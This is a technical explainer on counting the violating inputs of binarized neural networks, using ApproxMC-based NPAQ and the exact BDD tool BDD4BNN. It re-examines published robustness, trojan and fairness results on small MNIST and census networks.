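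Step 1 reaches the limit of 73 almost at once, so the counter turns to XORs. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions that are left:

| XOR constraints | Expected number of remaining solutions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,765,457 |
| 10 | 16,373 |
| 16 | 256 |
| 17 | 128 |
| 18 | 64 |
| 19 | 32 |

Usually, too many solutions remain with 17 constraints and few enough remain with 18. If a run finds 60 solutions with 18 constraints, its estimate is 60 × 2¹⁸ = 15,728,640, which is about 6% too low. Sometimes 73 or more solutions remain after the eighteenth constraint, so the run adds a nineteenth and multiplies the new count by 2¹⁹.

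A tolerance of 0.8 allows any estimate from about 9.3 million to 30.2 million. If a run stops at 18 constraints, any remainder from 36 to 72 gives an estimate in this range. The method works as long as the remainder is seldom far from 64.

### Why the remainder stays near its mean

An estimate can be far off even when each solution survives with the right probability. Suppose a counter halves the space by flipping a coin to decide whether to keep the input strings that begin with 1 or those that begin with 0. Each solution survives with probability 1/2. But if all 16.8 million solutions begin with 1, either all of them survive or none do, so the estimate is either twice the true count or zero.

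Random XORs avoid this because any two different solutions, y and z, pass a random constraint independently. A coin flip decides whether the constraint requires an odd or even sum, so y passes with probability 1/2. Given that y passes, z passes exactly when the constraint includes an even number of the positions where y and z differ. There is at least one such position, and a separate coin flip decides whether to include it, so an even number is as likely as an odd one. Both solutions therefore pass with probability 1/4, as two independent events would.

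The same argument does not extend to every group of solutions. For example, if 00, 01 and 10 all satisfy an XOR constraint on two bits, then 11 must satisfy it too. Independence between pairs is still enough to control the variance.

For each of the N solutions, define a variable that is 1 if the solution survives all m constraints and 0 if it does not. The number of remaining solutions, X, is the sum of these variables. With p = 1/2ᵐ, each variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the mean of X is μ = Np. Variances add up whenever the variables are independent in pairs, and therefore

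Var(X) = Np(1 − p) ≤ μ

The standard deviation is at most √μ. If 64 solutions remain on average, it is at most 8, or an eighth of the mean. With an average of only 4, it could be 2, or half the mean. The counter therefore stops adding constraints while dozens of solutions are left, not just one or two.

Chebyshev's inequality turns the variance into a probability. For any β > 0, X differs from its mean by βμ or more with probability at most Var(X)/(βμ)², which is at most 1/(β²μ). An estimate is too low if X falls below μ/(1 + ε), a drop of more than βμ for β = ε/(1 + ε). The upper end of the permitted range is further from the mean, so the same β covers both sides. Substituting it gives

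probability of a bad estimate at m constraints ≤ (1 + 1/ε)²/μ

At ε = 0.8 and μ = 64, this is just under 8%. The bucket limit includes the factor (1 + 1/ε)² because a smaller tolerance requires a larger remainder for the same reliability. The factor 1 + ε/(1 + ε) allows for remainders somewhat above the mean.

The complete proof also has to account for the fact that m is chosen during the run, based on the remainders themselves, so the run might stop too early or too late. In Chakraborty and colleagues' 2013 analysis, a single run stops in time and returns an estimate within the tolerance with probability above 0.6.

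Researchers have also tried XORs with fewer bits, which are easier for a solver but can increase the variance. *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020) compensates with an additional factor ρ in the limit. When ρ = 1, the limit is the same as in the 2016 algorithm.

### From 60% to any confidence

An estimator that succeeds in only 60% of runs can be made reliable by running it many times and taking the median of the estimates. The median can lie outside the permitted range only if at least half of the runs fail. When each run fails with probability below 0.4, this becomes very unlikely as the number of runs grows.

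Suppose five runs stop at 18 constraints with remainders of 60, 66, 35, 71 and 58. The run with 35 gives an estimate of about 9.2 million, which is outside the range. The median remainder is 60, so the counter returns 15.7 million. It would return the same number if the bad run had found almost no solutions. A mean would be more sensitive, because a single estimate of a billion would make it far too high.

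The 2013 proof bounds the probability of a bad median by about 3 × 0.98ᵗ for t runs. This falls to δ when t is ⌈35 log₂(3/δ)⌉, which is 172 runs for δ = 0.1. The bound is generous, and by calculating the probabilities directly Chakraborty and colleagues found that 41 runs were enough. The 2016 algorithm uses

t = ⌈17 log₂(3/δ)⌉

This gives 67 runs for δ = 0.2, 84 for δ = 0.1 and 140 for δ = 0.01, so making failure twenty times less likely takes only about twice as many runs. Reducing the tolerance ε adds more work, because the limit on each list's length grows roughly with 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 makes each list up to 18 times as long, and it made counting about 16 times slower in Baluta and colleagues' tests.

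In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved the guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### What the SAT solver contributes

The solver finds the remaining solutions, which are the assignments that satisfy the network's formula, the property and all m XORs. The counter excludes each solution before calling the solver again, so establishing that exactly 60 remain takes 61 calls.

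The counter does this for several values of m. The 2013 version tried m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, drawing new XORs for each value. In the 2016 version, the constraints for a smaller m are always the first few of those for a larger m, so the remainder can only shrink as m grows. The counter can therefore skip values of m and repeatedly halve the range it has to search. For 100 input bits, this takes about seven steps instead of up to 99. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the 2016 version as 10 to 100 times faster than the earlier one.

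The 67 runs, each with seven steps of up to 73 calls, need roughly 34,000 calls in total. Listing all 16.8 million solutions one at a time would take about 500 times as many. The advantage grows with the number of solutions, because a formula with 2⁹⁰ solutions needs hardly more calls than one with 2²⁴.

ApproxMC makes few calls to the SAT solver, but each call can take a long time, because it solves an NP-hard problem and every known SAT solver takes exponential time on some formulas. Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2013 that ApproxMC runs in polynomial time "relative to the oracle", which means that each call to the solver counts as one step, however long it takes.

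The XORs make the solver's work harder. A random XOR over 100 input bits includes about 50 of them, and writing out an XOR of 50 bits without helper variables takes 2⁴⁹ clauses. ApproxMC therefore relies on CryptoMiniSat, a solver that handles XORs directly. Kuldeep Meel's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), notes that long XORs still slow a solver down considerably. Baluta and colleagues used ApproxMC3, a later version with a faster solver. Yang and colleagues have since built a version whose solver handles both XORs and BNN neurons directly.

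Baluta and colleagues remark that doing without the solver is impossible in general unless NP = RP. Specifically, they rule out a randomized program that can estimate the count within a factor of 1 + ε, for any chosen tolerance ε, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε. Such a program could tell whether a formula has a solution, because its estimate must be 0 when the true count is 0 and positive otherwise. It could even construct a solution by fixing one variable after another and checking each time that the estimate stays positive. By verifying that solution, it would avoid ever wrongly reporting that one exists. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomized programs can solve in this way, sometimes wrongly answering no but never wrongly answering yes. Whether RP equals NP is an open question, but few researchers expect that it does.

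The obstacle is finding solutions, so counting is easier when solutions are easy to find. A formula in disjunctive normal form is an OR of ANDs, and any AND that does not contradict itself gives a solution. Exact counting is #P-complete even for these formulas, but in 1983 Richard Karp and Michael Luby gave a fast randomized approximation that uses only sampling.

For BNNs, the solver matters most when violating inputs are rare. If a fifth of the inputs in the region break the rule, a modest number of random draws gives a good estimate without a solver. But if only 500 of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs break it, random draws would practically never hit one. Three XOR constraints leave about 62 of the 500, and a solver that completes its search finds them all.

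## What did the 2019 study of robustness, trojans and fairness find?

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks and 1,056 counting problems about robustness, trojans and fairness. The networks were tiny by today's standards and the counter has faster successors, so the running times are out of date. The counts are still instructive, partly because the published tables contain enough numbers to test some of the conclusions.

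### The networks and the formulas

The digit networks take MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white. The census networks use records from the UCI Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset has 48,842 records, each with 14 attributes such as age, education and occupation. Baluta and colleagues sorted the values of numerical attributes such as age into a few broad groups, so that each record fits into 66 bits.

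Both kinds of network came in four designs, with hidden layers of 100 neurons, of 50 and 20, of 100 and 50, or of 200, 100 and 100. The digit versions have between 6,280 and 51,410 weights and biases, which is the range that Baluta and colleagues gave in their preprint. (The published paper has 4,692 to 53,010, because it adds four batch-normalization values per hidden neuron and includes the census networks, which have fewer inputs and outputs.)

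Of the 1,056 formulas, 960 concern robustness, 60 concern trojans and 36 concern fairness. NPAQ had one processor core, 4 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours for each formula. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, it finished 1,025, or 97.1%, nearly all within 12 hours. Of the 31 unfinished formulas, 27 came from the largest design. The share of inputs that satisfied a formula made little difference to the running time, as one would expect from the XOR method.

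### How many small changes fool a digit network?

For robustness, Baluta and colleagues sampled 30 test images and counted the nearby images that each network misclassifies. The table gives the average count per image, with the violation density in brackets.

| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 pixels changed | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 561 (11.1%) | 26,631 (16.5%) | 685,415 (17.5%) | 16,765,457 (22.3%) |
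| 50, 20 | 79% | 789 (15.6%) | 35,156 (21.7%) | 928,964 (23.7%) | 21,011,934 (27.9%) |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 518 (10.3%) | 24,015 (14.9%) | 638,530 (16.3%) | 18,096,758 (24.0%) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 664 (13.1%) | 25,917 (16.0%) | 830,129 (21.2%) | 29,138,314 (38.7%) |

The "up to 2" column covers the 5,051 images in the Hamming ball of radius 2. The other columns cover only the images at exactly the stated distance, of which there are 161,700 at distance 3, 3,921,225 at distance 4 and 75,287,520 at distance 5. The printed property has "at most k", but the percentages are correct only with these totals. So if you flip five random pixels in a test image, the single-layer network misclassifies the result more than a fifth of the time.

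The results behind these averages vary widely between images. Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020), in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*, reran the same 1,056 formulas and found that 126 have no solution. NPAQ reported a positive share for all but six of the trojan and fairness formulas, so at least 120 of the 126 are robustness formulas. For those, the network is right on every image in the region.

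Baluta and colleagues conclude that the single-layer network, although the least accurate, has fewer violating inputs than the other three at distances up to 5. Their table shows this only at distance 5. At smaller distances, the network with layers of 100 and 50 has the fewest. They also write that the most accurate network has the most violating inputs, but this too is true only at distance 5. That network's average at distance 5 covers only 13 images because NPAQ ran out of time on the other 17, and the average for all 30 might be quite different.

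The guarantee also does not establish the ranking, because the largest and smallest averages in each column differ by less than a factor of 1.8.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training defends a network against adversarial examples by training it on such examples with their correct labels. Baluta and colleagues tried two versions, with up to two changed pixels per example. In the first, they made all the examples in advance and retrained the network on these and the original images together. In the second, they made new examples during retraining and replaced half of each batch of images with them. They counted the violating inputs within distance 2 after one and five passes through the training data.

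| Hidden layers | Unhardened | In advance, 1 pass | In advance, 5 passes | During training, 1 pass | During training, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

Earlier work had suggested that unhardened BNNs might be more robust than hardened ones. Baluta and colleagues regard this as confirmed, because the unhardened network has fewer violating inputs in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

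I would expect a reader to find this convincing until they check the gaps.

Only one of these differences, 518 against 961, exceeds a factor of 1.8, and none reaches the factor of 3.24 that the guarantee requires for a comparison. Even with exact counts, 11 out of 16 would be weak evidence. Sixteen coin tosses give 11 or more heads about one time in ten, and these comparisons are not independent, because each unhardened network is compared with four hardened ones. The result also varies by network design. The unhardened version does better in all four comparisons for the single-layer network but in only one for the largest.

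ApproxMC's good record on other kinds of formulas suggests that the real errors are smaller, and averaging over 30 images should shrink them further. But when Zhang and colleagues compared NPAQ's estimates with exact counts on newly trained digit networks, most of them with the same layer sizes as here, only 89 of 115 estimates (77%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count, slightly below the promised 80%. Of the rest, 19 were too high and 7 were too low.

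Averaging did not always help. For a network with 100 hidden neurons and changes of up to two pixels, NPAQ's average over ten images was 875, while the exact average was 1,806. The shortfall from 80% to 77% could easily be chance, but the counter usually does far better than its guarantee, so it is odd that it missed so often. Perhaps the two programs handle some inputs differently, such as those where two classes tie. Zhang and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

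In the hardening experiment, each ball contains only 5,051 images, so a laptop could run every network on all of them and count the mistakes exactly instead of estimating them.

### Do trojans work on every image with the trigger?

The usual measure of a trojan's success is the share of test images that the network gives the attacker's chosen label, the target, once the trigger is added. NPAQ can instead count how many of all possible images containing the trigger get that label. The trigger here fixes 4 of the 100 pixels, which leaves 2⁹⁶ possible images, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

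Baluta and colleagues had 20 trojaned networks, one for each combination of four designs and five target labels, and saved three snapshots of each, after 1, 10 and 30 passes through the training data. NPAQ finished 55 of the 60 counts. (One estimate, 70.31%, is 45/64 of the region, so the counter presumably ended up with 45 remaining solutions and multiplied by 2⁹⁰.)

In 51 of the 55 cases, the trojan worked less often over all images than on test images. The last snapshot of the single-layer network with target 9 gave the target label to 77.7% of the test images but to only 0.19% of all images with the trigger, a 400-fold difference that an error factor of 1.8 cannot explain. The largest network with target 5 showed the opposite pattern, giving the target label to 12.0% of test images and 25.4% of all images.

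The two measures also often rank different snapshots highest. For each network, Baluta and colleagues picked the snapshot with the highest count and the one with the highest success on test images, and the two picks matched in 10 of 20 cases. Random picks from three snapshots would match in about 7, so the agreement is only a little better than chance. One of the 10 matches is uninformative because NPAQ had finished only one of that network's three counts. Some of the other picks depend on gaps so small that the guarantee cannot establish which figure is higher, such as 27.7% against 25.8%.

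Baluta and colleagues correctly infer that an attacker who wants to affect as many inputs as possible would fail on most inputs unlike the test images. But few attackers would have that goal. Someone who stamps a trigger on a real digit doesn't need it to work on images of static, so results on the test images are a better measure of the danger. The low counts do show that these networks have not learned a simple rule to output the target label whenever the trigger is present.

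The high counts are harder to interpret because the results include no counts for the networks before the attack. A network has to assign static to some class. If the original network already labelled most static as 1, a count of 70.31% for target 1 would be weak evidence about the trojan.

### For how many people does the prediction change?

For each change of a sensitive attribute, Baluta and colleagues measured fairness by separately counting the pairs of records whose predicted income stayed the same, rose, or fell. All figures are percentages of the possible pairs.

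| Change | Hidden layers | Same | Higher | Lower | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 100 | 89.22 | 0.00 | 10.78 | 100.00 |
| | 50, 20 | 76.59 | 4.09 | 20.07 | 100.75 |
| | 100, 50 | 72.50 | 4.37 | 21.93 | 98.80 |
| | 200, 100, 100 | 81.79 | 3.81 | 13.75 | 99.35 |
| Female to male | 100 | 89.17 | 9.13 | 2.07 | 100.37 |
| | 50, 20 | 74.94 | 18.69 | 6.58 | 100.21 |
| | 100, 50 | 80.04 | 9.34 | 12.11 | 101.49 |
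| | 200, 100, 100 | 83.86 | 5.84 | 10.19 | 99.89 |
| White to Black | 100 | 84.87 | 5.57 | 9.16 | 99.60 |
| | 50, 20 | 79.82 | 14.34 | 8.63 | 102.79 |
| | 100, 50 | 78.23 | 6.24 | 18.58 | 103.05 |
| | 200, 100, 100 | 82.21 | 5.84 | 10.35 | 98.40 |

On average, changing one sensitive attribute changes the prediction for about 19% of the possible pairs. The share ranges from about 11% to 26%.

The last column, which is not in the original table, helps check the estimates. Every pair falls into exactly one of the three groups, so exact shares would add up to 100%. The estimated shares add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%. Errors close to the permitted 80% would almost certainly have produced worse sums in at least some of the twelve rows. The check is much less strict for small shares than for large ones, because the sum would hardly change if the 2.07% in the table were really 3%.

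In a second experiment that covered some of the smaller shares, Baluta and colleagues repeated the three "higher" counts for the network with layers of 50 and 20, using tolerances down to ε = 0.1. The estimates at ε = 0.8 were only 3%, 5% and 9% above those at ε = 0.1. So the estimates on these census formulas seem accurate to within perhaps 20%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found larger errors on digits.

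The more precise counts took much longer. At ε = 0.8, each of the three counts took between 16 and 20 minutes. At ε = 0.1, the counts for race and gender took a little over 3 hours and the one for marital status almost 9. Lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 as well raised the first two to about 15 hours, nearly a fivefold increase, although the formula for the number of runs in the 2016 algorithm predicts only a doubling. The third ran past the 24-hour limit. For most purposes, the looser setting seems the better choice.

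The direction of the effect differs between networks trained on the same data. In the single-layer network, changing "female" to "male" raises the prediction 9.13% of the time and lowers it 2.07% of the time. In the largest network, the same change raises the prediction 5.84% of the time and lowers it 10.19% of the time. An auditor who examined only one design could easily misjudge the others.

Baluta and colleagues' text on marital status contradicts their table. They write that changing married to divorced moves the prediction from low to high in all four networks. But if we read the table's columns to match their text on gender and race, the change lowers the prediction more often than it raises it in every network.

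### Which inputs should count?

An auditor might object that the 19% does not describe any actual population. The log counts for marital status imply about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs, while the dataset has 48,842 records. The counts include every combination of real categories, so someone in the youngest age group with a doctorate and a long working week counts as much as a far more typical person. If the network behaves strangely mostly on such unusual records, the 19% is too high for real people, but it could also be too low.

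The objection is stronger for the trojan counts, where nearly all the images are noise, than for the robustness counts, where the images are close to real digits.

An auditor can remedy this by restricting the region, either by adding clauses that exclude impossible combinations or by counting only the records that differ from some real record in a few attributes. This works well when people can state the restriction as a rule. No one knows a short list of clauses that separates images of digits from static, so for images a ball around a real example is probably the best available region.

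The other remedy is weighted counting, in which likely inputs count for more. Baluta and colleagues left it for future work, and Dudek and colleagues took it up a year later. They give each input bit a probability of being 1. The weight of an input is the product of the probabilities of its bit values. The weighted count is the total weight of all solutions, which equals the probability that an input drawn with these bit probabilities satisfies the formula.

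For the "at least two of three" neuron, the violation density within distance 2 of 111 is 43% when all inputs count equally, but 23% when each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. The violating inputs are 100, 010 and 001, each with weight 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27, for a total of 6/27. The ball contains every string except 000, so its weight is 26/27, and the density is 6/26. The density falls because strings with more 1s, which the neuron classifies correctly, now have more weight.

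Dudek and colleagues obtain such numbers from an ordinary counter by adding helper variables. Unlike the helpers in the network's encoding, these must be included in the projected count. For a bit x with probability 2/3, one helper h and the clause x ∨ h are enough. There are two solutions when x is 1, because h can be 0 or 1, and one when x is 0, because h must be 1. The input 100 then has 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 solutions, and so do 010 and 001. Dividing the total of 6 by 3³ = 27 gives the correct weight.

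For a probability p/q, the helpers must have exactly p permitted settings when x is 1 and q − p when x is 0. For example, a probability of 7/10 requires three helpers, a, b and c. The condition a ∨ b ∨ c permits seven of their eight settings when x is 1, and a ∧ (b ∨ c) permits three when x is 0.

An older method could handle only fractions whose denominator is a power of 2, so it had to round 2/3 to, say, 3/4. This rounding cuts the probability of a 0 from 1/3 to 1/4. For a census record of 66 zeros, the weight becomes too small by a factor of (4/3)⁶⁶, or about 176 million.

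Exact weights make the formulas harder to count. Dudek and colleagues dropped the 126 formulas without solutions and gave each of the other 930 a limit of 8 hours. Their program solved 622 when every input bit had a probability of 2/3, and 394 when the probabilities were chosen at random from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They describe the method as limited to about 100 input bits.

These probabilities were test settings, not based on real digits or people, so the experiment measured speed and did not show how often the networks fail on realistic inputs. Better probabilities would help only partly, because the method treats the bits as independent, whereas a dark pixel in a digit usually has dark neighbours. Even if each pixel's probability matched its frequency in MNIST, the typical sample would still look like static, only denser in the middle. Census records have a similar problem. Marriage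 and age are related, and three independent bits cannot in general match the real frequencies of the five-way category they encode.

### What does density tell us about an attacker?

Weights do not answer the objection that attackers search for inputs instead of drawing them at random. Baluta, Chua and colleagues address this objection in a later paper, *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They give reasons for measuring density, while granting that an attacker would exploit the weakest point and that the distance to the nearest violating input might therefore seem to be the only number that matters.

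Their best argument comes from randomized smoothing, a defence that runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Whether that answer is right depends on the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, so a few violating inputs close to the original do no harm.

Suppose that network A is right on every image within distance 2 of a digit but gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the images at distances 3 to 5. Network B is wrong on one image at distance 1 and on 1% of those further out. A is better when measured by the distance to the nearest violating input, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. But if smoothing samples images uniformly from those within distance 5, the smoothed version of A misclassifies the digit, while the smoothed version of B classifies it correctly. B is therefore the better choice for a developer who plans to use smoothing.

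The density of violating inputs is also easier to measure than the distance to the nearest one. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on that distance, and a later attack may find a closer input. A proof that a region contains no violating inputs gives a lower bound, but attempts to prove this often run out of time on large networks. Baluta and colleagues propose a substitute called adversarial hardness, which is the largest perturbation size at which the density stays below a small threshold. They report that it correlates strongly with the perturbation sizes that prominent attacks need, and they suggest using it to compare the robustness of two networks. They also warn that it is technically different from the distance to the nearest violating input.

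The smoothing argument is sound, but it applies only to people who use smoothing, and it supports the safety of the smoothed classifier, not of the network inside it. The correlation is weaker support because it concerns only the attacks of the time. A better search could quickly find a violating input even in a network that has very few.

A high density is much more informative about attackers than a low one. On average, the single-layer network from 2019 misclassifies 11% of the images within two pixels of a test digit. An attacker flipping pixels at random on an image with that density would need about nine tries to cause a misclassification.

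## Can the violating inputs be counted exactly?

NPAQ's guarantee is too loose to rank most of the networks in the 2019 study. Exact counts would settle these comparisons. No exact method is likely to be fast for every network, but some work well on small networks or small regions. General exact counters such as Ganak and PBCount start from a formula, while other methods turn the network into a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph on which counting takes a single pass.

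### Counting on a decision diagram

A BDD tests one input bit at a time, always in the same order. Each node stands for a bit and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path ends at a leaf labelled 0 or 1, which is the function's value for the inputs that lead there.

A plain decision tree over n bits has 2ⁿ − 1 nodes. A BDD is usually much smaller because it merges nodes that have identical continuations and omits any node whose two edges lead to the same place. Threshold neurons allow a lot of merging, because all that matters about the bits tested so far is how many of their literals were true. The "at least two of three" neuron needs only four nodes:

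| Node | Bit tested | 1s so far | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Solutions from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | 0 | go to B | go to C | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| B | x₂ | 0 | leaf 0 | go to D | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | x₂ | 1 | go to D | leaf 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| D | x₃ | 1 | leaf 0 | leaf 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The last column gives the number of solutions at each node, which a program computes from the bottom up. D has one solution, x₃ = 1. At C, the edge for x₂ = 1 skips x₃ and leads to leaf 1, so it contributes two solutions, one for each value of x₃. The other edge leads to D and contributes one. The total at A is 4, so the neuron outputs 1 on 4 of the 8 inputs. The program visits each node once, so its running time depends on the size of the diagram and hardly at all on the number of solutions.

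To restrict the count to a region, the program combines two diagrams with AND. It walks down both at once and creates a node for each pair of nodes it meets. The ball of radius 2 around 111 contains every string with at least one 1, so its diagram has three nodes and seven solutions. All four inputs that turn the neuron on lie in the ball, so the other 7 − 4 = 3 inputs in the ball are violating.

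### From one neuron to a network

Zhang and colleagues built their tool BDD4BNN on this idea. It starts from the same "at least k of n" constraints as NPAQ but does not write them as clauses. The diagram for one such constraint has k(n − k + 1) nodes plus the two leaves, so "at least 50 of 100" takes 2,550 nodes, regardless of the order in which the bits are tested. The ball of radius 4 around a 100-bit image is another such constraint. It contains 4,087,976 images, and its diagram takes 480 nodes.

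The tool then works through the network layer by layer:

1. Build the diagram of the input region.
2. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, build the threshold diagram and link it to a new variable that stands for the neuron's output. Join these diagrams and the region's diagram with AND.
3. Eliminate the input bits from a copy of the result. What remains is the set of hidden patterns that inputs in the region can produce.
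4. Build the next layer in the same way, but only for the patterns from step 3. Connect it to the earlier layers by eliminating the neurons in between.
5. For each class, build the diagram of the comparisons that the class has to win, and connect it to the rest.

With ten classes, this gives ten diagrams over the input bits alone. Each input in the region leads to leaf 1 in exactly one of them, so the ten counts add up to the size of the region. The tool has eliminated the variables for hidden neurons and never needed helper variables for sorting, so it can't count an input twice. The number of violating inputs is the size of the region minus the count for the correct class.

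Step 3 matters a great deal for small regions. Over the ball of radius 2 around a 100-bit image, a first hidden layer of 50 neurons can have at most 5,051 of its 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns, because the ball contains only 5,051 images. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the extended journal version of the work, reports the effect on a network with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. The new version of the tool took 0.42 seconds with the step and exceeded the 8-hour limit without it.

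The tool also runs faster when it joins the neurons in each half of a layer separately and then combines the halves, rather than adding neurons one at a time to a growing diagram. The final diagram is the same, but the intermediate ones are smaller. For a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, this cut the time at distance 4 from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds.

### Where the size explodes

Single neurons and balls have small diagrams, but combining them can produce large ones. The AND of two diagrams with a and b nodes can have up to a × b nodes, and combining a layer of 100 neurons takes 99 ANDs.

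In a network with 64 input bits and ten hidden neurons, two settings of the first 32 bits can share a node only if every continuation gives the same result for both. For one neuron, the two settings only need to contain equally many true literals. For ten neurons with different weights, all ten running totals generally have to agree, which is rare. The first 32 bits have 2³² settings, or about 4.3 billion, so the diagram can become enormous in the middle. The tool failed on such a network when the region was the whole input space, even with 39 parallel workers. Zhang and colleagues succeeded on a network with 36 input bits and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, covering all 69 billion inputs in about three hours with about 153 million nodes.

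A small region avoids much of this growth because few settings of the first 32 bits occur in it. On the network with 64 inputs, counting over the ball of radius 6 took about 3 seconds.

Wide layers cause a related problem. The tool tests a layer's inputs before the variables for its outputs, so the diagram needs a separate node at the boundary between them for every hidden pattern that can occur. A wider layer tends to produce more distinct patterns, up to one for each input in the region.

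The order in which the diagram tests the bits can also greatly affect its size. For example, a diagram that checks whether two 20-bit strings are equal has 60 nodes if it tests the first bit of each string, then the second bit of each, and so on. It has over three million if it tests the whole of one string before the other, because it needs a separate path for every possible first string. Finding the best order is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues test the pixels row by row, so a better order might extend the method somewhat.

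### How far the exact counts reached

In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 12 networks on MNIST, with between 9 and 784 input bits, up to four hidden layers and at most 200 hidden neurons. (This text counts each of their "internal blocks" as a hidden layer.) The smallest networks were barely better than guessing, and the best reached 88% accuracy. Each job ran on one processor core with an 8-hour limit, on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The table gives average times in seconds for balls around ten images, one per digit, excluding images on which the tool failed.

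| Input bits | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 | Distance 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75% | 0.65 | 22.7 | 653 | 17,399 (1 failed) | all 10 failed |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71% | 0.14 | 1.95 | 44.5 | 1,147 | 12,491 (1 failed) |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77% | 1.99 | 63.3 | 1,429 | 17,039 (4 failed) | all 10 failed |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87% | 12.4 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 403 | 11,058 (1 failed) |
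| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88% | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 238 |

Across the eight larger networks, the tool finished every ball up to distance 4, 75 of 80 at distance 5 and 48 of 80 at distance 6. Most failures involved layers of 100 neurons. The journal version also suggests that width limits the tool more than depth or the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and a single layer of 100 neurons, the tool failed on eight of ten images at distance 5, despite using 39 workers and 256 gigabytes of memory. With four layers of 50, it finished all ten, in four and a half minutes on average.

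How much the diagrams improve on checking every image depends on the network. About 4.1 million images lie within distance 4 of a 100-bit image, and the diagrams for the single-layer network used about 1.6 million nodes, so they barely compressed the list. One core should be able to run a network this small on all 4.1 million images in seconds, whereas the diagram took 653 seconds. Checking the 1.27 billion images within distance 6, where the diagram failed every time, would probably take minutes.

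With 784 pixels, the diagram is clearly worth building. The ball of radius 4 contains 15.7 billion images, while the diagram for the network with four layers of 50 needed fewer than 500,000 nodes, or one for every 32,000 images. The ball of radius 6 contains over 300 trillion images, far too many to run through a network one by one. The tool still finished nine of the ten cases at that radius.

Zhang and colleagues report that BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ on four networks at distances 2 to 4, with NPAQ run at the same settings as in 2019. The speedup was largest on the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons at distance 2, where BDD4BNN averaged 0.14 seconds and NPAQ 188 seconds. It was smallest on the two networks with a layer of 100 neurons, at distance 4. On the single-layer network, each additional pixel of distance roughly quadrupled NPAQ's time and increased BDD4BNN's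 about thirtyfold. If these trends continued, the two would take about the same time at distance 5. On the network with 784 inputs, BDD4BNN was 693 to 1,250 times faster across all three distances.

The journal version repeated the comparison on 30 images per network. The new tool completed all 360 counts, while NPAQ completed 294. On those 294, the new tool without parallel workers was 3 to 2,389 times as fast as NPAQ.

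Neither comparison includes trojans or fairness, and the method seems poorly suited to both. A trojan count with four fixed pixels leaves 96 of 100 bits free, and a census record has 66 bits. When Zhang and colleagues fixed most pixels and let the others vary, BDD4BNN finished on every network only when 25 or fewer bits were free. For large, loosely restricted regions like these, the approximate counter is still more useful.

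### NPAQ was more accurate than it first appeared

Exact counts can also be used to check approximate ones. In the 2021 comparison, NPAQ's errors were surprisingly large, but in the journal version all 294 estimates were within 20% of the exact count.

A difference in definition almost certainly explains this. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues called a nearby image violating if the network's label for it differed from the true digit. NPAQ compares that label with the one the network gives the original image, and the journal version adopts this definition. The two definitions agree when the network classifies the original correctly, but these networks often did not. The network with layers of 50 and 20 misclassified six of the ten originals.

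The 2021 appendix lists how many nearby images that network assigns to each label, so one can redo the comparison. Suppose each of the six misclassified originals has the most common wrong label in its ball of radius 2.

| Distance | Exact average, against the true digit | Exact average, against the network's own label | NPAQ's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,261 | 1,531 | 1,601 |
| 3 | 64,372 | 65,168 | 66,562 |
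| 4 | 1,829,103 | 1,603,318 | 1,636,070 |

Under NPAQ's own definition, its averages are within 5% of the exact ones. (Another figure from 2021 is simply impossible. For the network with layers of 100 and 50, the average share of violating inputs at distance 4 is given as 97%, but the same paper puts the share at 3% or less for four of the ten images.)

The better agreement makes the 2019 robustness counts more credible than NPAQ's guarantee alone would. A gap of 20% or more between two of their averages probably reflects a real difference between the two networks, but it does not show that the training method caused the difference.

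### Learning or compiling a diagram

In 2019, before BDD4BNN, Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi published a method that represents a BNN as a diagram, which it learns by querying the network. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the learner proposes a diagram and a SAT solver searches the region for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. If the solver finds one, the learner corrects the diagram and tries again. Learning a diagram with n nodes over m bits takes n such checks and about 6n² + n log m queries about single inputs. For 12,000 nodes, that is over 860 million queries.

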